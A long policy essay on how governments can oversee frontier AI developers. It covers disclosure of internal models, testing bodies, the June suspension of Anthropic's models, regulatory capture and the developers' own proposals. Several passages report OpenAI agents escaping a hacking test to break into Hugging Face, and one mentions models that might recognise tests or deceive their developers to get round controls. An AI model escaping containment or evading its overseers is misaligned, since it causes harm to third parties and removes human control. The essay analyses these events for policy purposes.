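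The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025 would let the Department of Energy ask developers of the largest models for their code and weights, but the department couldn't ask if it didn't know that a developer had such a model. The bill's main sanction, a ban on deploying a model without complying, applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper think that a company could break this law for years with a powerful internal model, and that nobody outside would find out unless an employee told them.

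Officials know which companies train frontier models, because training them takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of money. They don't know which models those companies are running or what the models can do. A law could close that gap by requiring every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI development to report its internal models. Officials would not have to prove anything about a particular model first.

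New York's law does part of this. Large developers will have to register with a state office and renew the registration every two years. California has no such register. Both states require large developers to send officials a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

These summaries give officials only a limited view. Neither state requires the test results behind them, so officials have to take the company's word. Both laws call for a review of risks before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model can also change a great deal in three months. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further every day and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may have quite different abilities, but the company decides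 whether any single change was large enough to disclose.

In the EU, developers that follow the code of practice must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, but they must submit a detailed report on its capabilities only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper think that building a model into a system for the developer's own use would usually count as placing the model on the market, but no court has ruled on this.

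The break-in at Hugging Face shows how late officials can learn about an internal model. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20. A quarterly summary at the end of June would probably not have helped, because the managers who would have approved it did not yet see the danger. A duty to report every escape within 72 hours might have helped if the team that saw the agents had been able to send the report.

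### What three governments have to work with

The main civilian testing body in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a small organisation in some disorder. It gets $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

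Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees will change or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that softened its findings would be worse for the public than a small one that published them unchanged.

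AP puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year. The institute can pay for its own simulations and publishes many of its results. But ministers created it without legislation, and Rost points out that it can't compel a developer to provide a model, require changes or block a release. Its work on frontier models before release therefore depends on developers' consent, and nobody has to tell Parliament if a developer refuses.

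The European Commission has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Since August it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that refuse. Its AI Office does this work, advised by a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can formally alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Rost reports that much of the wider European system was not yet working in early 2026. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both national authorities that the AI Act requires. These gaps matter less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, than for AI in hiring or policing.

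| Body | Resources | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year, no permanent head | No, it relies on agreements with developers | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of them on frontier models, and a panel of up to 60 experts | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |

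Britain therefore has more practice at testing, and the EU has more power. Each could copy the other fairly easily, since a British statute could make access compulsory and the AI Office could hire more testers. Both would still face gaps in the science, because, as Sayash Kapoor told AP, there is no standard way to test how safely agents behave, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only that the agent booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made while booking it.

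### The June suspension of Anthropic's models

In June the US government stopped a frontier model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

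On June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Commerce Department's order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The legal basis was unusual. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a certain export from now on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, although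 its order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

It is doubtful that Anthropic had exported anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign national the model's weights would probably count as an export. But Fable users receive only answers to their questions, not the weights, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it.

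Commerce can answer that access gradually releases the technology, because a foreign developer with access to a model can distil some of its abilities into another one. Anthropic itself has often warned about this kind of distillation. The Harvard essay finds the argument weak, because the export rules don't treat the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

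The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, who had recently been the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its statement on the day of the order that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known.

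This was a dispute about marginal risk. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reports that researchers at the federal testing centre examined its safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. If this is all correct, Amazon's finding added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

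Anthropic didn't deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Commerce's letter had given no details of its concern, and officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet build a model that nobody can trick, so a government that withdrew models over findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases.

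The government eased the order on June 26 by letting a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press, also covered those organisations' foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

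Meanwhile, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, according to Raj (2026) in *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. OpenAI announced the restricted release on June 26. The Next Web (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government was approving customers one at a time. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked having the government pick the customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

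### Acting without a standard

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the best case for the government. If officials think a model might give foreign attackers a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to cut off access first and settle the technical argument later, because an outage is reversible and a successful attack on a power grid may not be. An official with a report from a respected company and only hours to decide could reasonably have cut off access.

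But this policy works badly if officials receive such reports often. Suppose they get 20 in a year, and one is serious. Suspending the model for 19 days after each would keep it off for 380 days, more than a year. Now suppose that a government team tests each report within a day while the model stays on, and that it flags 90% of serious reports and 10% of harmless ones. On average, it would flag 0.9 serious reports and 1.9 harmless ones. If officials suspended the model only after a flag, it would be off for about 53 days. The public would be exposed to the serious problem for a day during testing, and the team would have a 10% chance of missing it.

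A power to halt models is much more useful to a government that can test quickly. Officials also need to agree beforehand on what they are looking for, and Anthropic said after the suspension that no government has an agreed standard for when to act. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate, and therefore what score justifies a suspension.

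A published standard would also protect the government. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities, and that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials may have acted only because they feared an attack, but without a standard that applied equally to OpenAI, they had no good way to prove it.

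### Congress, an agency or the White House

The executive branch is much faster than Congress. On June 4, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft of their bill and asked for comments without setting a deadline, according to FGS Global. Eight days later, the Commerce Department stopped two models with a letter. The bill was still not law in December. The executive branch also has the intelligence agencies, so it knows the most about threats.

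Its weakness is that officials are hard to hold to account. They wrote the June letter in private and could grant or refuse exceptions as they liked. Congress has exempted export controls from much of the law on challenging agencies in court, so it is harder for a company to get a judge to review such an order. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter also draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

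Congress has the best claim to decide how much risk is tolerable, because voters can remove its members and read the laws it passes. But its grasp of the technology is much weaker. Specialists at its Office of Technology Assessment explained technical questions to members until Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

An expert agency falls between the two. It has to publish a draft regulation, answer comments and give reasons that a court can examine. This usually takes a year or more, but it lets companies and critics point out mistakes before the rule takes effect. An agency can also keep specialists for years, if it can pay them and political leaders leave them alone.

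Expertise doesn't guarantee good regulation, as the US Atomic Energy Commission showed. A 1954 law made it responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and keeping reactors safe. The commission owned national laboratories and had developed reactors itself, so few regulators have known more about their subject. Yet in hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own experts testified that the commission's criteria for emergency cooling systems were inadequate, and critics accused it of hiding the experts' doubts. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

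The federal AI centre could develop the same conflict. Its new name refers to both innovation and standards, and Trump has said that his Super Intelligence Force will keep the United States dominant in AI. Testers who answered to people with that goal would be under pressure to find that American models were safe. But a separate body responsible only for safety may become too cautious, because it gets blamed for accidents but not for useful products that never appear. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of such caution.

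The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also affects how Congress should write a law that relies on an agency. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Since the decision, judges decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose Congress regulated models with "advanced hacking abilities" and an agency applied this to a small firm's distilled model. The firm could argue in court for a narrower meaning, and the judge would not have to accept the agency's view.

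Congress can largely avoid this problem by directing the agency in the statute to define the term. The Court accepted such delegations, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Courts still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a test worked. *Loper Bright* is therefore a reason to write clear delegations rather than to leave agencies out. The ruling also weakens Commerce's position on exports, because a judge who reached the question would not have to agree that answering a foreigner's questions exports a model.

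Congress, an expert agency and the White House have different strengths, so it makes sense to divide the work among them. Congress could set the level of risk and the duties to report, an agency could define the tests and update them, and the executive could have an emergency power that lapses unless someone justifies it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, limits provisional orders to 45 days.

### Closing the gaps

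Congress can make developers report what they know about frontier models even if it doesn't understand those models itself. It could require every large developer to list the models it uses internally, hand over the test results behind its risk assessments and report any agent that leaves its assigned environment. Officials would then know which models exist and could ask for more about particular ones.

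Rost recommends borrowing a method from the FDA to deal with models that keep changing. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it may make without a new review. A frontier developer could agree that it may retrain an internal model on new company code, but must notify officials before giving the model internet access or letting it start training runs. The developer could still be wrong about what a permitted change does, and Rost warns that a model able to recognise tests might get round such limits.

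Officials also need access to the versions of a model that developers use internally. Kwon and Casper report that developers often do their own research with "helpful-only" versions, which they have trained to comply with any request. Testing the public version would reveal little about the risks of the helpful-only ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and a few officials inside each frontier developer could do a comparable job. This would cost little because there are so few of these companies, though they would reasonably ask for strict rules on who may see the weights and how officials store what they learn.

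Access is of little use without people who can interpret the results. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and a leading developer can offer several times as much. If the centre hired 50 specialists at $400,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, twice its present budget. That is a large increase for the centre but very small compared with the cost of the rules it would help write. If a rule costs $20 billion a year, a team that made it 1% cheaper would save $200 million a year, ten times its own pay.

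Secondments, in which specialists work for the government for a year or two, are quicker than building a permanent staff and bring in people who have recently trained models. A specialist on loan from a developer may hesitate to criticize an employer they expect to return to, so an agency would be wise to keep them away from decisions about that company. Academics on loan have a weaker conflict of interest but may not have worked with the largest models.

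Whistleblowers can tell officials about problems that a developer's managers have missed or hidden. S.B. 53 requires large developers in California to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. But the law's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer running hacking tests who noticed agents reaching the internet might have to ask a lawyer whether the law covered their job before telling anyone outside the company. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in New York's law. Congress could protect every employee and contractor who reports such a danger to a named agency, which would then know which company to question and which records to demand.

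## Should AI developers write the rules?

Officials who know too little about frontier models could let developers write the rules. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered Congress a plan for regulating the leading developers, including themselves.

Engineers at AI developers would avoid mistakes that an official could easily make. For example, an official who had read about the July break-in might propose that a person check everything agents send one another during a hacking test. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about 29 weeks of full-time work. An engineer who runs these tests would know this, and might suggest software that scans every message and passes the suspicious ones to a person.

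Developers can also correct a proposal quickly, as OpenAI did in about three months. In June, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommended that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". This duty would probably not have covered the break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model. In August the company asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that a company should also promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems its models break into during development.

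Finally, a company may comply more readily with a rule that fits its work. A company that helped write the rule will also struggle to claim later that nobody could comply. These advantages matter most for work that officials rarely see.

But developers also know which rules would cost them least. Suppose escaping agents do $600 million of damage a year to other companies. Strictly isolating the tests would prevent 90% of the damage and cost the developer $200 million a year. Monitoring would prevent half the damage and cost $20 million. Isolation would leave society $340 million a year better off, and monitoring $280 million.

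A developer that doesn't pay for the damage will prefer monitoring, which is $180 million cheaper than isolation. The developer can give Congress accurate evidence that monitoring works without mentioning isolation. Officials who don't know what isolation costs may never learn that they chose the worse rule, even though the developer told them nothing false.

### What regulatory capture means

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather have barriers to entry than cash subsidies, because new competitors would arrive to share the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American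 airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

Railways used regulation against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

An industry can win such rules in a democracy because the gains go to a few companies while the cost is spread across everybody. Suppose a rule brings five companies $200 million each and costs 300 million people $4 each. The public loses $1.2 billion and the companies gain $1 billion. Each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying for the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to fight it for the sake of $4.

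People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Stigler wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule", which a critic in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, thinks is too strong. Some of Stigler's own evidence also suggests that politics can favour small companies. In 1959, the government gave the smallest refiners oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. The exemptions for small developers in American frontier AI laws fit that pattern.

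In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) accept that capture is a real threat but think people diagnose it far too readily. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they define it as regulation that an industry repeatedly and deliberately directs away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, a critic therefore has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry deliberately caused the move.

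Much of the popular evidence doesn't meet this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote a letter advising a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

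The public interest is the hardest part to establish. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes Congress has passed. This works when an agency bends an existing law, but not when companies are trying to influence the statute itself, as they are with frontier AI.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule that still does some good. If the imaginary developer deliberately steered Congress towards monitoring, that would be weak capture, because the public would still gain $280 million a year, instead of $340 million. A better rule would help the public, but repealing this one would make things worse.

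### A company that asks for stricter rules

OpenAI's request to California shows why a company's support for a rule does not prove regulatory capture. OpenAI lobbied against S.B. 53 in 2025, then asked a year later for the law to require monitoring and stronger security throughout development. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared works on AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of meeting such requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state requirements, warning Governor Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb costs that large firms can.

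Kimura added that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI may have wanted a barrier to competitors, concluded from the break-in that every developer needed monitoring, or noticed that it was already paying for monitoring while its rivals were not. Its support for the rule is compatible with all of these motives. Current law weakens the theory that OpenAI wanted a barrier, because S.B. 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies would face the new costs only if legislators extended the duties to them.

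A similar dispute arose over American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the standard once they complied with it. He presumed they liked that its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could also explain why nobody opposed the standard. Cotton dust causes lung disease, so workers could benefit from the limit whatever the firms' motives.

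Rules can also favour large companies without anybody intending it. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug testing, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Established firms can pay for the tests that the Food and Drug Administration requires much more easily than small ones can. Regulators have to weigh this disadvantage against the harm from drugs that don't work or aren't safe. For monitoring, they would weigh the competition it discourages against the break-ins it prevents.

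### Too much information

Companies can also dominate a regulator without persuading it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how interest groups gain control of regulations by supplying too much information. The law requires an American agency to consider the comments it receives on a draft regulation but puts almost no limit on their volume. Letters, meetings, technical comments and threats of appeal can overwhelm the agency's staff. Groups with less money then drop out because they can't keep up.

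If a developer sent an agency 5,000 pages about how to measure hacking ability, a specialist reading 100 pages a day would need 50 working days to finish them. A rival company could hire people to check the work, but a charity with three employees could not. Wagner thinks this much material can shut out small groups even when officials resist industry pressure and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Wagner's account therefore covers cases that Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture excludes, because their definition requires intent.

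*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), published in November, provides some of the best evidence on who supplies information about AI. The study covers 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and uses a language model to find the sources each comment cited. The table gives the number of citations that the study's statistical model implies for a comment of typical length.

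| Who wrote the comment | Citations |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation, and cited websites far more often than research. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. The risk may instead come from particular organisations. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of organisations' citations of their own work.

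But the study is a weak test of Wagner's theory because it compares comments of equal length. Wagner worries about volume, and a company that sends ten times as many pages could overwhelm an agency even while citing less per page. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, because a developer can describe its own tests without citing anybody, while a university has to cite research on how agents escape from tests.

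Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what effect the citations had. Many of the proposals have not led to a regulation, so there is often no outcome to examine. They also cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Officials sometimes acknowledge a comment to protect a rule in court but reject the requested change.

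### Lobbying and campaign money

Public comments leave out private meetings, campaign donations and job offers. Kevin Wei and three colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen described direct advocacy, ten described influence over academic research, and nine described the control of information. The experts worried mainly that this would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. The interviews help show where to look for industry influence, but they record experts' beliefs and don't measure how often the influence works.

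The companies' federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent about $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from about $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025.

Campaign contributions are much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it sees as excessive AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded that group. Anthropic and OpenAI's president are therefore funding opposite sides of the debate over regulation, so it is misleading to speak of a single industry interest.

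New York's RAISE Act is one of the stronger possible examples of regulatory capture. Industry groups lobbied against the bill, and the final version dropped the legislature's ban on unreasonably risky releases. But Governor Kathy Hochul had other reasons to follow California's milder law, including the White House's threats against state AI laws. A critic would still have to show that lobbying caused the change and that the ban would have served the public better.

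### Two proposals from June

The proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026 show what developers write when they can choose the rules themselves. Both would require safety frameworks, outside checks and protection for whistleblowers. They differ most on what happens when a check finds problems.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates a model? | The federal AI centre, before public release | The developer, with an independent evaluator giving a second opinion |
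| Can government stop a release? | No | Yes, under several possible designs |
| What if an evaluation is missing? | The developer may release the model if the centre misses its deadline | Government may act against the developer |
| What happens to state laws on the same risks? | Congress should override them once the federal framework is in place | Congress should override them only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals |

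Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal centre would recommend safeguards and the developer would decide whether to release the model. Suppose the centre found that a filter on requests about biological weapons stopped only half of experts' attempts to get round it. The company would have to publish the finding and its response, but could release the model the same day. OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. That week, Sam Altman planned to urge Congress not to require government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

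Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and lists several options. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Violations include failing to complete an evaluation, using an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and giving the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

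One suggested limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If officials thought a model was dangerous, but the developer and a qualified evaluator both disagreed, the officials could do nothing. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also make the government depend on the evaluator when an independent opinion from its own experts would be most useful.

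Some of the developers' proposals would help their businesses as well as improve safety. For example, Anthropic wants official channels for reporting unauthorised distillation of its models. These could stop a hostile government from acquiring a dangerous ability, but also stop a cheaper competitor from taking Anthropic's customers.

Neither proposal clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face a month later. OpenAI's reporting duty applies to deployed models. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control, but only if it causes death or injury, and the attack injured nobody. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. Anthropic could argue that this includes some of what the agents did, but a victim of a similar attack would want a clearer rule.

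### What OpenAI's proposal leaves out

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) goes through OpenAI's text provision by provision in a commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan thinks the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice, because the evaluator can't stop a release. Publishing a warning doesn't prevent a catastrophe, and a lawsuit can't undo one.

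The deadline makes this worse. If the centre could complete ten evaluations a year and developers finished 25 models, they could release 15 without a completed evaluation. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the centre was busiest, and suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of automatically allowing release.

Khan also worries that Congress might override state laws before a federal system is working, leaving neither in force for a time. Congress can override state laws with a few sentences, but the federal centre may need years to develop its tests and hire enough people. OpenAI says that federal law should override state laws only once the federal framework is in place, but a statute would have to define when that is.

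The most important question may be who designs the tests. OpenAI wants the federal centre to work with developers on ways to measure how far AI can improve itself, using data the developers supply. Whoever chooses the measure affects which models count as dangerous, even if Congress writes the law. Khan accepts that the centre can't develop these measures without industry expertise, and recommends that it make the final decision itself, publish its methods and have independent experts check them. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might also be able to evaluate their models directly instead of building a new industry of private assessors.

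By September OpenAI was asking for more. Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The company also endorsed four California bills, including some it had not supported before, saying that recent progress in AI had changed its mind. But Lehane's article does not propose letting any agency block a release, and it refers readers to the June proposal for details.

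### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly shown members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that could cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

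This is narrower than the June framework, under which a missing evaluation could be enough to stop further releases. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The reported wording also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage next month, the expected loss would be $1 billion, but a judge might decide the chance was too small to justify a halt.

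The rule against action by other agencies would benefit Anthropic by preventing another suspension like the one in June. But the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, and the June order was a poor model for regulation because the government had no published standard. Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Because the draft is private, most people can't check that judgement. Anthropic said in its public framework that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal law. The draft would override some of California's rules, and whether it meets that condition depends on details the public hasn't seen.

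### Biologists at Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes written good rules for their own work. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and not to do the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, then wrote official guidelines with help from a committee of mostly scientists. The NIH director issued them in June 1976 after a public hearing.

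Scientists did most of the drafting, but other people could overrule them. The NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that broke the guidelines. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a citizens' panel examined them. Congress considered legislation but did not pass any. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments.

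This is encouraging, but the guidelines never had to contain a disaster, so their success is little evidence of how well they would have contained one. Commercial pressure was also much weaker than it is on AI developers today. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technology, was founded only in 1976, and the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. Frontier developers compete for customers and pay for their own research, so no government funder has the power over them that the NIH had over the researchers it funded.

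### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's employees did much of the work of showing that the 737 MAX met safety standards, though Boeing did not write those standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out parts of certification on its behalf because it doesn't have enough specialists to check everything itself. The FAA can take back any of this work or reject the result.

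The FAA could use that power only if it knew what to look for. The aircraft's new flight-control system could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. As a result, neither the group's report nor the manuals airlines gave their pilots mentioned the system.

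Boeing had a financial reason to keep training requirements low, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing also paid the employees who did certification work for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee obtained, 39% of them reported possible "undue pressure".

After the two crashes, the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. By then Congress had changed the law to require FAA approval of the employees who did this work, and to let the FAA penalise managers who interfered with them.

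The FAA had used forms of delegation for decades while American air travel became extremely safe, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. But if a regulator with long experience, mature tests and the power to ground an aircraft could miss a change like this, the new federal AI centre could easily miss one too. A law that relied on developers' own test results would at least need to require them to report important changes and to protect testing staff from their managers.

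### Drafting the EU code of practice

The European Union gave developers a smaller role in writing its code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published three drafts between November and March, took comments on each, and finished the code on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

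The Commission could have rejected the code and written binding rules instead, but in August 2025 it approved the code, as did a board of national representatives. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still had to obey the AI Act.

Critics still thought developers had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that developers had separate workshops with the expert chairs, while civil society groups had fewer chances to take part. During the drafting, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to a list of additional risks to consider. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

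Companies had asked for a shorter list, so it is reasonable to suspect capture. But the experts may have thought that discrimination belonged under other parts of EU law, or that signatories would do better work on fewer risks. The drafts are public, so researchers can at least see what changed and when, which they can't do for Anthropic's bill.

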